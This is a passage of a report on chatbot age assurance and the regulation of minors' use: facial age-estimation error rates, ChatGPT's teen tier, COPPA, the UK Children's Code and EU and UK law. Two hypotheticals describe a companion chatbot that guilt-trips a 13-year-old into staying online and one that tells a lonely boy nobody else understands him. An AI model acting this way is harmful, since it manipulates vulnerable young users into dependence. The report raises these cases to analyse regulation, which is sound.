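The errors also differ by sex and by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity. When the estimated age had to be at least 25, Yoti's algorithm passed 11% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 12% of those born in East Asia and 5% of those born in Eastern Europe. For boys, the figures were 1.2%, 2.0% and 0.6%. Most algorithms made this mistake more often with girls, but one from Neurotechnology passed 76% of the boys born in East Africa and 39% of the girls. A company that published only an average across all groups would hide differences of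 this size.

Newer algorithms seem to be narrowing the gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic differences were falling in the May 2026 update. Dermalog's algorithm had the lowest rate of minors passing Challenge 25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. The article gives only an overall rate, not one for 17-year-olds, so we can't compare it directly with Idemia's 1.9%.

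Companies' own figures tend to be better than NIST's. Yoti's internal tests in 2025 put its average error at 1.1 years for ages 13 to 17 and 2.1 years for ages 18 to 24, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. For the older group, NIST measured errors of 2.4 years on arrest photographs and 4.3 on border photographs. NIST didn't test live sessions, in which a user can turn on a light or hold the phone straight. A good selfie may therefore give a better estimate than a border webcam photograph, though one taken in a dark room may not.

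### Australia's trial

The Australian government commissioned a trial of age assurance before its social media law took effect. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) describes about 28,000 facial tests, mostly on school students, so the trial is more informative than most about mistakes with teenagers.

The table shows the share of people at each age whom the systems judged to be 16 or over. It combines results from six providers.

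| True age | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |

If the systems had overestimated and underestimated equally often, slightly fewer than half of the 15-year-olds would have passed. The 73% pass rate therefore suggests that they tended to overestimate teenagers' ages. The results would have been worse if the trial had not excluded two other providers for consistently poor performance at this age limit.

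The report is also inconsistent about how often the systems wrongly refused older teenagers. Its table gives 13.9% for 16-year-olds and 8.7% for 17-year-olds, but its text gives 8.5% and 2.6%. The table above uses the figures from the report's table.

The trial's organisers say that anyone who expects the technology to enforce an exact age misunderstands it. They recommend a buffer, a range of estimates that trigger a further check. A service for over-18s might accept people estimated to be 21 or older, refuse those estimated to be under 15 and ask everyone in between for other evidence. For a limit of 18, wrong passes became rare only when the estimate required to pass was about 21 or 22. The advice is reasonable, but it means that a selfie alone can't separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, which an age tier for chatbots must do.

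The trial's main report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025), concludes that age assurance can be private, robust and effective in Australia, and that performance was broadly consistent across demographic groups. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 for those with the darkest. The organisers judged this acceptable under a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination, which allows differences of up to 20%. But average error doesn't show how often each group is wrongly passed or blocked. The age estimation report says that wrong passes were more common among users with darker skin, and that the trial had tested too few Indigenous Australians to be sure how well the systems worked for them.

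John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report and press release. A spokesperson for eSafety told Biometric Update that the tools needed more training, particularly for ages 13 to 15 and for the range of ethnicities in Australia. The raw error rates support that view more than the trial's headline finding.

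### Checking documents

A document check reads a date of birth from a passport, driving licence or similar record. The service may also compare the photograph with a live selfie, to stop a teenager from using an older sister's licence. For someone with a genuine document, this is the only method here that can reliably tell whether they turned 18 yesterday or will turn 18 tomorrow. Its mistakes come mainly from borrowed or forged documents. The Australian trial's organisers warn against comparing error rates across methods, because the inputs and accuracy measures differ.

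The method excludes people without suitable documents. The trial's organisers say that Indigenous people, recent migrants and younger people are less likely to have official identification. The system is more likely to mistake an 18-year-old than a 40-year-old for a minor, yet an 18-year-old who doesn't drive or travel could find it harder to leave the teenage tier.

Checking documents also intrudes most on privacy, because the company that does it learns the user's name and face as well as their age. OpenAI has called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. The compromise is greater for a chatbot than for an off-licence, since people may have told the chatbot about an illness or a divorce. Keeping the identity check separate from the chats reduces the risk to privacy.

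Stored identity documents can leak. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord said that a breach at an outside company might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The outside company had used the photographs to review appeals about age, so some of the people at risk were presumably adults trying to correct a mistake.

A company can limit the damage by deleting documents quickly, but it may have reasons to keep them. The Australian trial found providers building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Nobody had required these tools, and the providers were apparently trying to anticipate what regulators might want. The trial's organisers warned that keeping data unnecessarily could increase the risk of privacy breaches.

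### App stores, devices and parents

A chatbot company can also rely on someone else's knowledge of a user's age. A parent might enter a child's birthday when setting up a phone, and the phone or app store could then send each app the user's age band. Google's Family Link works similarly within Google's own services. Some providers in the Australian trial combined parental controls, mobile phone records and identity checks with such signals from devices.

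This could be better for privacy than having every app ask for a selfie, because an app needs only the age band. But it gives Apple, Google or the phone network more power over who can use which apps, and one wrong birthday would spread to every app. It also works badly for children who share a family tablet or use a chatbot through a web browser on another computer.

This method depends on parents, and some won't take part. Every app might treat a teenager as an adult if her parents never set up her phone as a child's device. The trial's organisers also warn that parental controls may not adapt as children mature and need more privacy. They give no error rate for parents' signals to compare with the rates for selfies. That rate would depend largely on how many parents set up the device correctly, which a laboratory test can't measure.

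### How ChatGPT combines the methods

ChatGPT starts with the least intrusive methods and asks for more evidence only if someone wants to leave the teenage tier:

1. The user gives a date of birth. If it makes them 13 to 17, they go into ChatGPT for Teens.
2. Age prediction analyses accounts whose users say they are adults, and its result can change over time.
3. If the system predicts that the user may be under 18, it moves the account to the teenage tier. OpenAI sends the user an email and displays a prompt in ChatGPT.
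4. A user who is over 18 can verify their age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.
5. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teenage protections and OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the images. Users can cover the number on their document before they photograph it. Users without a camera for the selfie can submit a government document instead, but OpenAI doesn't describe an alternative for adults who have neither.

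The account stays active throughout, so an adult who refuses to verify their age can still use the teenage version. But OpenAI says some accounts may get a separate notice that requires verification by a deadline.

OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when its information about a user is incomplete. It can't be applying this rule very strictly, because it knows almost nothing about new accounts and would have to start most new adult users in the teenage tier. OpenAI must therefore have chosen how much doubt to tolerate, but it hasn't disclosed the amount.

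The selfie is the weakest point in this sequence. A 17-year-old whom the system has correctly identified as a minor can take one, and if Persona mistakes her for an adult, OpenAI will stop checking her age. One mistake could therefore override every correct prediction. In the Australian trial, Persona's average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups of participants. OpenAI doesn't say what estimated age a user needs to pass. A threshold of 18 would let many 17-year-olds through, while a threshold of 25 would require most university students to show a document.

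### A worked example with a million accounts

To see how the two mistakes add up, suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its age prediction catches 88% of minors, in line with the 12% miss rate reported for ChatGPT, and wrongly flags 5% of adults as minors. The account total, the 10% and the 5% are invented for illustration.

| | Placed in the teenage tier | Given the adult version | Total |
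|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system misses 12,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. The share of the teenage tier who are adults is

45,000 ÷ (88,000 + 45,000) ≈ 34%

so about one in three people in the tier shouldn't be there, although the system is right about 95% of adults. This happens because the service has nine times as many adults as minors, so even a small error rate among adults affects a lot of people. On a service where half the users were minors, the same system would produce a teenage tier in which only about 5% were adults.

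The company can catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it will also restrict more adults by mistake. In a hypothetical example, the system gives each account a score for how likely it is to belong to a minor, and the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The table shows what happens as the company lowers the score at which it restricts an account.

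| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6% | 25,000 | 14,000 | 16% |
| 88% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 95% | 12% | 5,000 | 108,000 | 53% |
| 99% | 31% | 1,000 | 280,000 | 74% |

Raising the share of minors caught from 88% to 95% catches 7,000 more minors and restricts 63,000 more adults, or nine adults for each extra minor. Going from 95% to 99% restricts 43 adults for each extra minor. The ratio rises because the last few minors use the service much as adults do. Moving the threshold can't reduce both the number of minors missed and the number of adults restricted, but a more accurate system could.

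These are the numbers before anyone appeals. Suppose 60% of the 45,000 restricted adults verify their age. Then 27,000 would return to the adult version and 18,000 would stay restricted. Suppose also that a quarter of the 88,000 minors in the tier submit a selfie to verify their age, and a fifth of those pass. Another 4,400 minors would then get the adult version, raising the total by more than a third to 16,400. An error rate for age prediction alone can therefore make the whole system look better than it is.

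### Age checks in practice

Australia's law provides the best evidence of what happens when age checks reach millions of users. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many children lost access, because many people have several accounts and some of these may have been unused. In the follow-up survey, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account had fallen only from 52.4% to 42.1%.

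Parents reported a larger fall. In a survey in January and February 2026, 49.7% said their child had an account before the restrictions and 31.3% said their child had one afterwards. Their children were slightly younger on the whole (8 to 15), but parents may also have known less about what their children were doing. The share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3% in the later survey. A company or government that relied on parents' reports could therefore overestimate how well its age checks were working.

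Most of the children who kept their accounts didn't have to get around a sophisticated age check. eSafety found that 50.2% said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had misjudged their age. Fewer children got help from a parent or used a virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise a user's location, than gave a false age. More may turn to such methods if the platforms begin checking everyone.

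ChatGPT's age prediction avoids part of this problem because it runs in the background without the company having to ask. But it relies on accounts, so it has much less to analyse when a teenager uses ChatGPT without logging in.

eSafety also found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. This matters because estimates vary from one photograph to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues tested algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina had taken every day since 2000, and the estimates varied considerably from day to day. If a 17-year-old had a 6.7% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, her chance of passing at least once in five attempts would be

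1 − (1 − 0.067)⁵ ≈ 29%

The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who looks young in one selfie is likely to look young in the next. A company can largely prevent users from passing by retrying if it limits attempts or asks for a document after the first failure. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the number of selfies a user can try.

### Whether to use the teenage tier when in doubt

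The main argument for defaulting to the teenage tier is that an adult wrongly placed there has a reason to report the mistake, which makes it easier to correct than placing a teenager in the adult tier. A teenager who enjoys the adult version has good reason to keep quiet.

The size of the possible harm matters too. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, M the harm of giving a minor the adult version and A the harm of restricting an adult. Restricting the account does less expected harm than leaving it alone if

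p × M > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A ÷ (A + M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. The threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad. Someone who says "when in doubt, protect the child" is judging that missing a minor is worse than restricting an adult, and should be willing to say roughly how much worse.

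The harm to adults misclassified as minors is easy to underestimate. Some cannot verify their age because they have no suitable document and their faces look too young, and others may reasonably refuse to send a photograph to a company they have never heard of. A new prediction can also remove someone's access to the adult version without warning after a year of use. An adult who relies on ChatGPT as a romantic companion could lose that relationship overnight.

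OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it predicts are under 18, so each adult it wrongly restricts may cost it revenue. That should encourage it to wrongly restrict fewer adults, but it could also tempt it to tolerate missing more minors. If OpenAI published both error rates, with results for each year of age from 13 to 20, outsiders could see which mistakes it was accepting.

The harm from each mistake depends on how the two versions differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* links the launch of age prediction to OpenAI's plan to give adults previously restricted content. OpenAI postponed its "adult mode" in March 2026, after its wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed it. If ChatGPT offered erotic material, a minor mistaken for an adult could see much more than she can now, and a 12% error rate would be much harder to defend.

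A company can set a different threshold for each feature. It could require strong evidence of adulthood for erotic roleplay, because a mistake could expose a 13-year-old to it and most adults would lose little by having to verify their age. It could turn memory off only when it has good evidence that the user is a minor, since experiments have found that memory has little effect on adults' attachment and none has tested it in minors. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can still use ChatGPT's saved memories, but an adult whom Google treated as under 18 would lose Gemini's saved information along with the riskier features.

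## Children's privacy law: COPPA and the UK Children's Code

When a chatbot stores a line such as "Has fallen out with her friend Jess", the company is keeping personal information about a minor, and privacy law limits what it can do with that information. The laws described here govern what companies may collect, use and keep, and none of them rests on a finding that memory makes minors dependent. They still affect memory, because a company that must ask a parent before storing anything, or must leave optional data collection off, may find it simpler not to offer minors the feature.

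### Which services COPPA covers

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, protects people under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended that rule. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

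A company has duties under COPPA if its service is "directed to children" or if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child. eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the US government's online text of the rule, lists what the FTC considers when applying the first test, including subject matter, animated characters, music, advertising and evidence about who uses the service. A chatbot that helps with spelling and appears as a cartoon dragon would probably count as directed to children, but ChatGPT probably wouldn't, although many children use it.

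COPPA also has a middle category for services that are directed to children but don't have them as their main audience. These services can ask visitors' ages first and apply COPPA only to those under 13. They must ask neutrally, without pre-filling an adult's birth year or encouraging children to lie.

The COPPA rule doesn't define actual knowledge. A company knows a girl is under 13 if she enters a birth date that makes her 12, but usually doesn't if she claims to be 20. The FTC says companies running general-audience services have no duty to investigate visitors' ages. It is less clear whether a company knows she is under 13 when she mentions in a chat that she is in sixth grade. A chatbot's memory could make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know, because the software might save "is 12 years old" to her profile and use it in every later reply.

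COPPA gives general-audience companies some reason not to find out whether a user is under 13. Many American children use chatbots before that age, and those who give a false age may get none of the law's protection.

### A chatbot that remembers a 12-year-old

Suppose a company does know that a girl is 12, and she tells its chatbot that a friend has read her private messages aloud and that her parents argue about money. Under the eCFR text, personal information includes anything about a child or her parents that the company collects from her online and combines with an identifier, such as her device number. Both disclosures would count if the company stored them in her account. The chats they came from would count too, so turning memory off would not free the company from COPPA.

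Before collecting any of this information, the company must tell a parent what it plans to do and get verifiable consent. It can ask the parent to sign a form, use a payment card or submit an identity document and a photograph of their face. It must also get new consent for any material change in how it uses the information. A company that added memory to a chatbot a parent had already approved would probably have to ask for consent again.

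The parent can later review what the company has collected, have it deleted and refuse further use, though the company may then end the child's service. These rights go much further than ChatGPT's controls for teenagers, which don't let parents read conversations. The rights could also harm some children. If a 12-year-old told a chatbot that her father frightened her, he could ask to see what she had said, and the rule's section on parents' reviews makes no exception for this.

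A company doesn't need consent to use an identifier such as a cookie number to personalise content, provided that it collects no other personal information. This exception doesn't cover a chatbot that stores what a child says, because it collects far more than an identifier. A service may also answer a child's spoken question without consent if it deletes the recording immediately and collects nothing else. A voice assistant that keeps a record of the conversation could not use this exception.

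The amended rule forbids companies to keep children's information indefinitely. They must publish a policy that gives their purposes, their business need to keep the information and a deadline for deleting it. But the FTC accepts personalisation as a purpose, and lets a company keep information for a set time after the child last used the service. A company could therefore promise to delete memories a year after a child's last visit, and a child who chatted every week from age 8 to 12 could still build up four years of them. Because the limit mainly protects children who have stopped using a chatbot, it does little to address the argument about dependence, which concerns children who can't stop.

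The COPPA rule is stricter about giving a child's information to other companies. A parent must consent separately to the disclosure unless it is integral to the service, and the FTC says that disclosing information to train AI is not integral. A company that trained its own models on a child's chats would still have to tell the parent and get consent, but it wouldn't need separate consent for the training.

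### Prompts and personalisation

In January 2024, the FTC proposed to stop companies from using identifiers they had collected without consent to prompt children to use a service. Supporters said such techniques exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities. Opponents pointed to useful prompts, such as homework reminders. The FTC dropped the proposal as too broad, but said it could still use its general power over unfair or deceptive practices against companies that encourage prolonged use in ways that increase the risk of harm.

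The FTC also considered whether to distinguish personalisation that the user chooses from personalisation that the company decides on. A coalition of state attorneys general wanted to allow only the first kind without a parent's consent. The distinction would fit chatbots quite well. A child who asks a chatbot to remember her spelling list has chosen that personalisation, but not a background process that searches her old chats for her interests. The FTC declined to adopt it. Some objectors had said the line was unclear, and others had said that personalisation by companies can help children learn.

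Both proposals concerned information that companies collect without consent, so neither would have stopped a chatbot from storing information about a child whose parent had consented.

### Data collected to establish age

Age checks create a problem under COPPA because a company may need a selfie to learn that a user is 12, but it should get a parent's permission before taking a selfie of a 12-year-old. In the 2025 rulemaking, one industry commenter asked for an exception covering photographs used to estimate age. The FTC replied that it had not proposed one, and added that age information from a source other than the child, such as a reliable outside platform, doesn't count as personal information under the rule. This helps companies that get an age band from an app store.

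The FTC changed its approach in February 2026. In its *COPPA age verification policy statement*, it noted that some states now require certain services to verify age, and said it would not take action under COPPA against general- and mixed-audience services that meet certain conditions and collect information without parental consent solely to determine users' ages. PPC Land's *FTC gives age verification tech a COPPA enforcement shield* reports that the policy covers estimation and inference as well as document checks.

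Companies must not use the information for anything else, according to *FTC issues COPPA enforcement policy statement promoting age verification technology*, a summary by the law firm Keller and Heckman. They must also take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate, but the FTC's announcement doesn't give a maximum error rate. Services aimed mainly at children under 13 should still assume that every user is a child.

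A selfie that a company collects and then deletes fits these conditions well. Age prediction fits less neatly, because it may use messages the company collected in order to answer them. In either case, a result showing that the user is under 13 could give the company the actual knowledge that triggers COPPA's other duties.

The statement describes how the FTC will use its discretion and does not change the law. The FTC approved it by a vote of two to none. The agency also plans to review the COPPA Rule, and the statement will lapse when final amendments on age verification are published, unless the FTC withdraws it sooner.

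### A 14-year-old and the bills in Congress

If the girl were 14, COPPA would not require the company to ask her parents before storing the same notes, or to delete them by any date. The FTC could still act if the company deceived her or treated her unfairly. Chatbots usually have a minimum age of 13, probably more because COPPA covers only children under 13 than because of any judgement about what 13-year-olds can handle.

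COPPA's retention limit applies to information that a company collected "from a child", so it arguably still covers what a user said at 12 after she turns 13. To be safe, a company would need to record when it stored each memory.

COPPA 2.0, a bill that would extend protection to teenagers, passed the Senate without opposition on 5 March 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey celebrates unanimous Senate passage*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that it would restrict the collection of data from people aged 13 to 16 without their consent. The bill would also ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers and create an "Eraser Button" for deleting their information (Office of Senator Bill Cassidy, *Cassidy Legislation to Protect Children and Teens Online Passes Senate*, 2026).

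Under this bill, the 14-year-old could apparently agree to the chatbot's memory feature herself. That respects her growing independence, but a teenager who already relies on a chatbot is likely to say yes. The eraser might help her more, because she could use it once she regretted what she had told the chatbot.

The House of Representatives passed its own version on 29 June as part of the KIDS Act, a larger package approved by 267 votes to 117. *Bipartisan smorgasbord of children's online safety legislation passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) reported that the package was unlikely to pass the Senate. A Senate committee later advanced four other proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a text since then, so COPPA still covers only children under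 13.

### What the UK Children's Code requires

The UK's Children's Code, formally titled *Age appropriate design*, protects children, defined in the Data Protection Act 2018 as everyone under 18. The Act required the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, to write the code. It applies to online services that children are likely to use, even those designed for adults, so it would cover a general-purpose chatbot with many teenage users.

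The UK Children's Code explains how companies should follow data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), when they handle children's data. It creates no separate offences, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the courts must take it into account where it is relevant, so a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it has obeyed the law.

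The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) traces the Code's main principle, that a child's best interests should be a primary consideration, to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Code also aims to respect children's growing capacity to make their own choices. The table applies the best-interests principle and five of the other 14 standards to chatbots. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not rulings by the ICO.

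| Standard | Requirement | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration | Explain how memory helps a teenager, as well as how it brings her back |
| Age-appropriate application | Establish age with a certainty suited to the risk, or apply the Code to all users | Use more than a typed birth date if the chatbot stores intimate disclosures |
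| Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what is needed for the parts of the service the child is knowingly using | Leave a quarrel with a friend out of notes meant for homework help |
| Default settings | High privacy, unless there is a compelling reason for another default | Start with optional memory off |
| Profiling | Off by default, unless there is a compelling reason; protect children from harmful effects | Do not infer a teenager's moods from old chats unless she turns this on |
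| Nudge techniques | Do not push children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy | Do not write "I'd understand you better if I could remember you" beside a bright "Yes" button |

The second standard in the table gives companies a way to avoid age checks. According to the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code*, a company that can't or chooses not to establish users' ages should apply the Code to all of them. For example, a company could leave its chatbot's memory off for all users until they asked for it, and would not need to check anyone's age to set that default.

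Some standards in the UK Children's Code require a company to know only whether a user is under 18. For others, including those on parental controls and nudges, the ICO recommends different designs for different age ranges. The Code's annex on child development separates ages 13 to 15 from 16 to 17, whereas ChatGPT for Teens puts both groups in one tier. OpenAI could weaken parents' control over ChatGPT's memory when a child turns 16 without any change in the law.

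Parental supervision also affects children's privacy. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, says that a service should tell children about parental controls and show them when they are being monitored. COPPA focuses instead on what parents must know.

### Could memory be on by default for a 15-year-old?

OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT's saved memories start on or off for teenagers in the UK. The ICO appears not to have decided whether having them on by default would comply with the Code.

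One reading is that it would not. A chatbot can answer a question about fractions without remembering a quarrel the user mentioned last week, so memory is an extra that a teenager can choose to turn on. The standards, as reproduced by EdLaw, require a company to "demonstrate a compelling reason" for a less private default. Convenience seems a weak reason when turning the feature on takes a few seconds. Google also withholds Gemini's saved information from minors, which makes it hard to argue that a chatbot needs memory to work.

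A chatbot that extracts a teenager's interests and worries from past chats may be profiling her. Data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person's personal aspects, such as preferences, health or behaviour. A summary of what makes her anxious could meet that definition, though a note of her exam dates is much less likely to.

On the other reading, memory is part of the service a teenager wants. A good tutor remembers earlier lessons, and explaining an illness or a bereavement again each day could be distressing. The chatbot's notes may be visible only to the teenager, who may be able to delete them. Memory might also help the chatbot recognise a problem that builds over several weeks. A company could offer these benefits as a compelling reason, particularly if it had tested them with teenagers.

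The first reading seems stronger for a background process that collects details nobody asked it to keep. The second is more convincing when a teenager says "remember that I'm dyslexic", because she knows what she is asking for and why. A company could respect both readings by leaving automatic memory off, saving what a teenager asks it to save, and offering her the rest in neutral words.

A commercial benefit would probably not be enough. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the ICO's 2019 draft considered a company's commercial interests unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The draft also listed "sticky" features, which keep people on a service, under harmful uses of data. The passage on sticky features is the part of the Code closest to the argument about dependence. But to use it against memory, the ICO would need evidence that memory harms children, and experiments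 haven't yet shown that it does.

### Snapchat's My AI

The ICO has already investigated My AI, a chatbot used by teenagers in the messaging app Snapchat. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all users on 19 April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May.

The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (October 2023) reported a provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the privacy risks before the launch, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17. Data protection law requires such an assessment before a company begins processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people.

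Snap sent the ICO its fifth assessment on 22 November and defended itself at a hearing in December. The ICO (2024) accepted the assessment the following May. According to *Snap My AI*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, the revised assessment examined the risks to teenagers in more detail and explained how far each protection would reduce them. It also considered whether generative AI would increase the amount of especially sensitive data Snap handled, such as information about health and sexuality.

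The earlier assessments included a statement that My AI posed a high risk to children which Snap had not reduced. If that were true, Snap should have consulted the ICO before going ahead. Snap said the statement was a mistake and did not reflect its view, and the ICO accepted its evidence.

When the ICO closed the case, one of its directors called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024). Snap had to think harder about teenagers and write down its reasoning, but the ICO did not order it to remove My AI. Bird & Bird points out that the ICO did not consider in its decision whether the chatbot complied with other parts of data protection law. The decision therefore leaves open whether the ICO would accept memory as a default, though a company that chose that default should expect to show the ICO a careful assessment.

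### The 2025 changes to UK law

Parliament has since put part of the Code's reasoning into law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 81* (2025) amends Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into the design of their services. Companies whose online services children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters". These include children's different needs at different ages and stages of development, according to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles.

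The 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* credits the amendment to Baroness Beeban Kidron, the campaign group's honorary president, and calls it a significant win. A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information* is more reserved and suggests that the new provisions clarify and reinforce existing duties. This may be why the ICO updated its guidance in May 2026 without a consultation. The ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025) confirmed on 19 June 2026 that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force.

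A company must consider these matters, but the amendment does not require a particular memory setting. A chatbot company could still give 13- and 17-year-olds the same default, but it would now have more trouble defending that choice if it had never considered how the two ages differ.

### Replika and the GDPR

The UK GDPR began as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applies in EU countries. Under the EU version, if a company relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16, a parent must give or authorise that consent. Countries may lower this age to no less than 13. Italy chose 14 and the UK chose 13. Companies can sometimes rely on another legal basis, such as needing the data to fulfil a contract, so parental consent is less central than it is under COPPA. People can also ask a company to erase their data, including data they provided as children.

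Italy's data protection authority applied the GDPR to Replika, a chatbot run by the American company Luka. It banned Replika in February 2023 and reaffirmed the ban in April 2025, citing continuing risks to minors and vulnerable people, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*.

The authority also fined Luka €5 million. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros imposed* explains that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. Luka said minors couldn't use Replika, but until the same date it had no way of checking users' ages at sign-up or afterwards. The authority found several deficiencies in the age checks Luka later introduced. Luka's privacy policy also failed to meet the law's requirements.

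These failings would have been unlawful even in a chatbot that kept no memory of users between conversations. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, lists legal articles on lawful processing, clear information, data minimisation and protection by design. A companion chatbot could meet these requirements and still store a user's secrets, as long as it had a legal basis and kept no more than it needed.

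The Italian authority left it to a separate inquiry to determine whether Luka had a valid legal basis for processing data throughout the life of the AI system behind Replika. That processing could include training the model as well as running the chatbot. If the authority finds some of it unlawful, deleting a teenager's saved memories might not be enough, because a later model could already have been trained on her conversations.

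## AI and online safety law in the EU, the UK and the US

COPPA and the UK Children's Code limit what companies may do with minors' data, while other laws limit how a chatbot may behave towards minors. No general law in the EU or the UK requires companies to offer minors a separate version of a chatbot, but new laws in California and New York effectively do, and both restrict chatbot memory.

### The EU AI Act

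Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

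Suppose a companion character tells a 13-year-old that it will be heartbroken if she logs off, and she stays up most of the night for weeks and starts missing school. A regulator could argue that the design exploited her age and caused significant harm. It wouldn't need to prove intent, because an effect on her behaviour is enough.

The case for applying the ban to a chatbot that remembers a quarrel with a friend and asks about it is much weaker. A regulator would struggle to show that memory by itself was likely to cause significant harm, because there is little experimental evidence against it. A warm style would be easier to argue against, since the European Commission warns in its February 2025 guidelines on the ban that systems imitating human emotion could foster unhealthy attachment in children.

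Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure may help a young child who would otherwise think a person was replying. It probably does little to prevent attachment, since the adults in Kirk and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI and some still became attached.

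Neither article requires a company to find out how old its users are. A company could give a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old the same chatbot, with the same memory features, and comply with both articles.

### When the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms in the EU, comes closer to requiring an age tier. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this article recommend that platforms not turn on AI chatbots automatically for minors or encourage minors to use them. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

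The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public at their request. Instagram does this, so the guidelines are relevant to Meta AI when it appears there. Only the person using ChatGPT sees its replies unless they share them, so ordinary conversations with ChatGPT probably fall outside Article 28. Character.AI is harder to classify because users publish characters for anyone to find but talk to them in private.

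Very large search engines have separate duties under the DSA, including assessing risks to minors. Those duties could apply to a chatbot's search feature even if Article 28 doesn't cover its conversations.

Article 28 does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. A company can therefore choose safe settings for everyone instead of checking ages, as it can under the UK Children's Code.

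### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for search engines and for services on which users see each other's content. According to a November 2024 open letter from Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, it covers a chatbot service if users can make their own chatbots available to other users, if the chatbot searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. Character.AI fits the first description. The Act may not cover a chatbot that only answers one user in private, without searching the web.

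Since 25 July 2025, covered services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from content such as pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service that allows such material for adults must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from seeing it. In practice, this is an age-tiered content filter. However, the duties mostly concern particular kinds of content, and a chatbot might tell a lonely boy every night that nobody else understands him without ever producing content of those kinds.

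In February 2026, the UK government said it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. That would help with material that is criminal whoever receives it, such as encouragement to commit suicide. It would not by itself require companies to restrict memory or companion characters for minors.

### California's two laws

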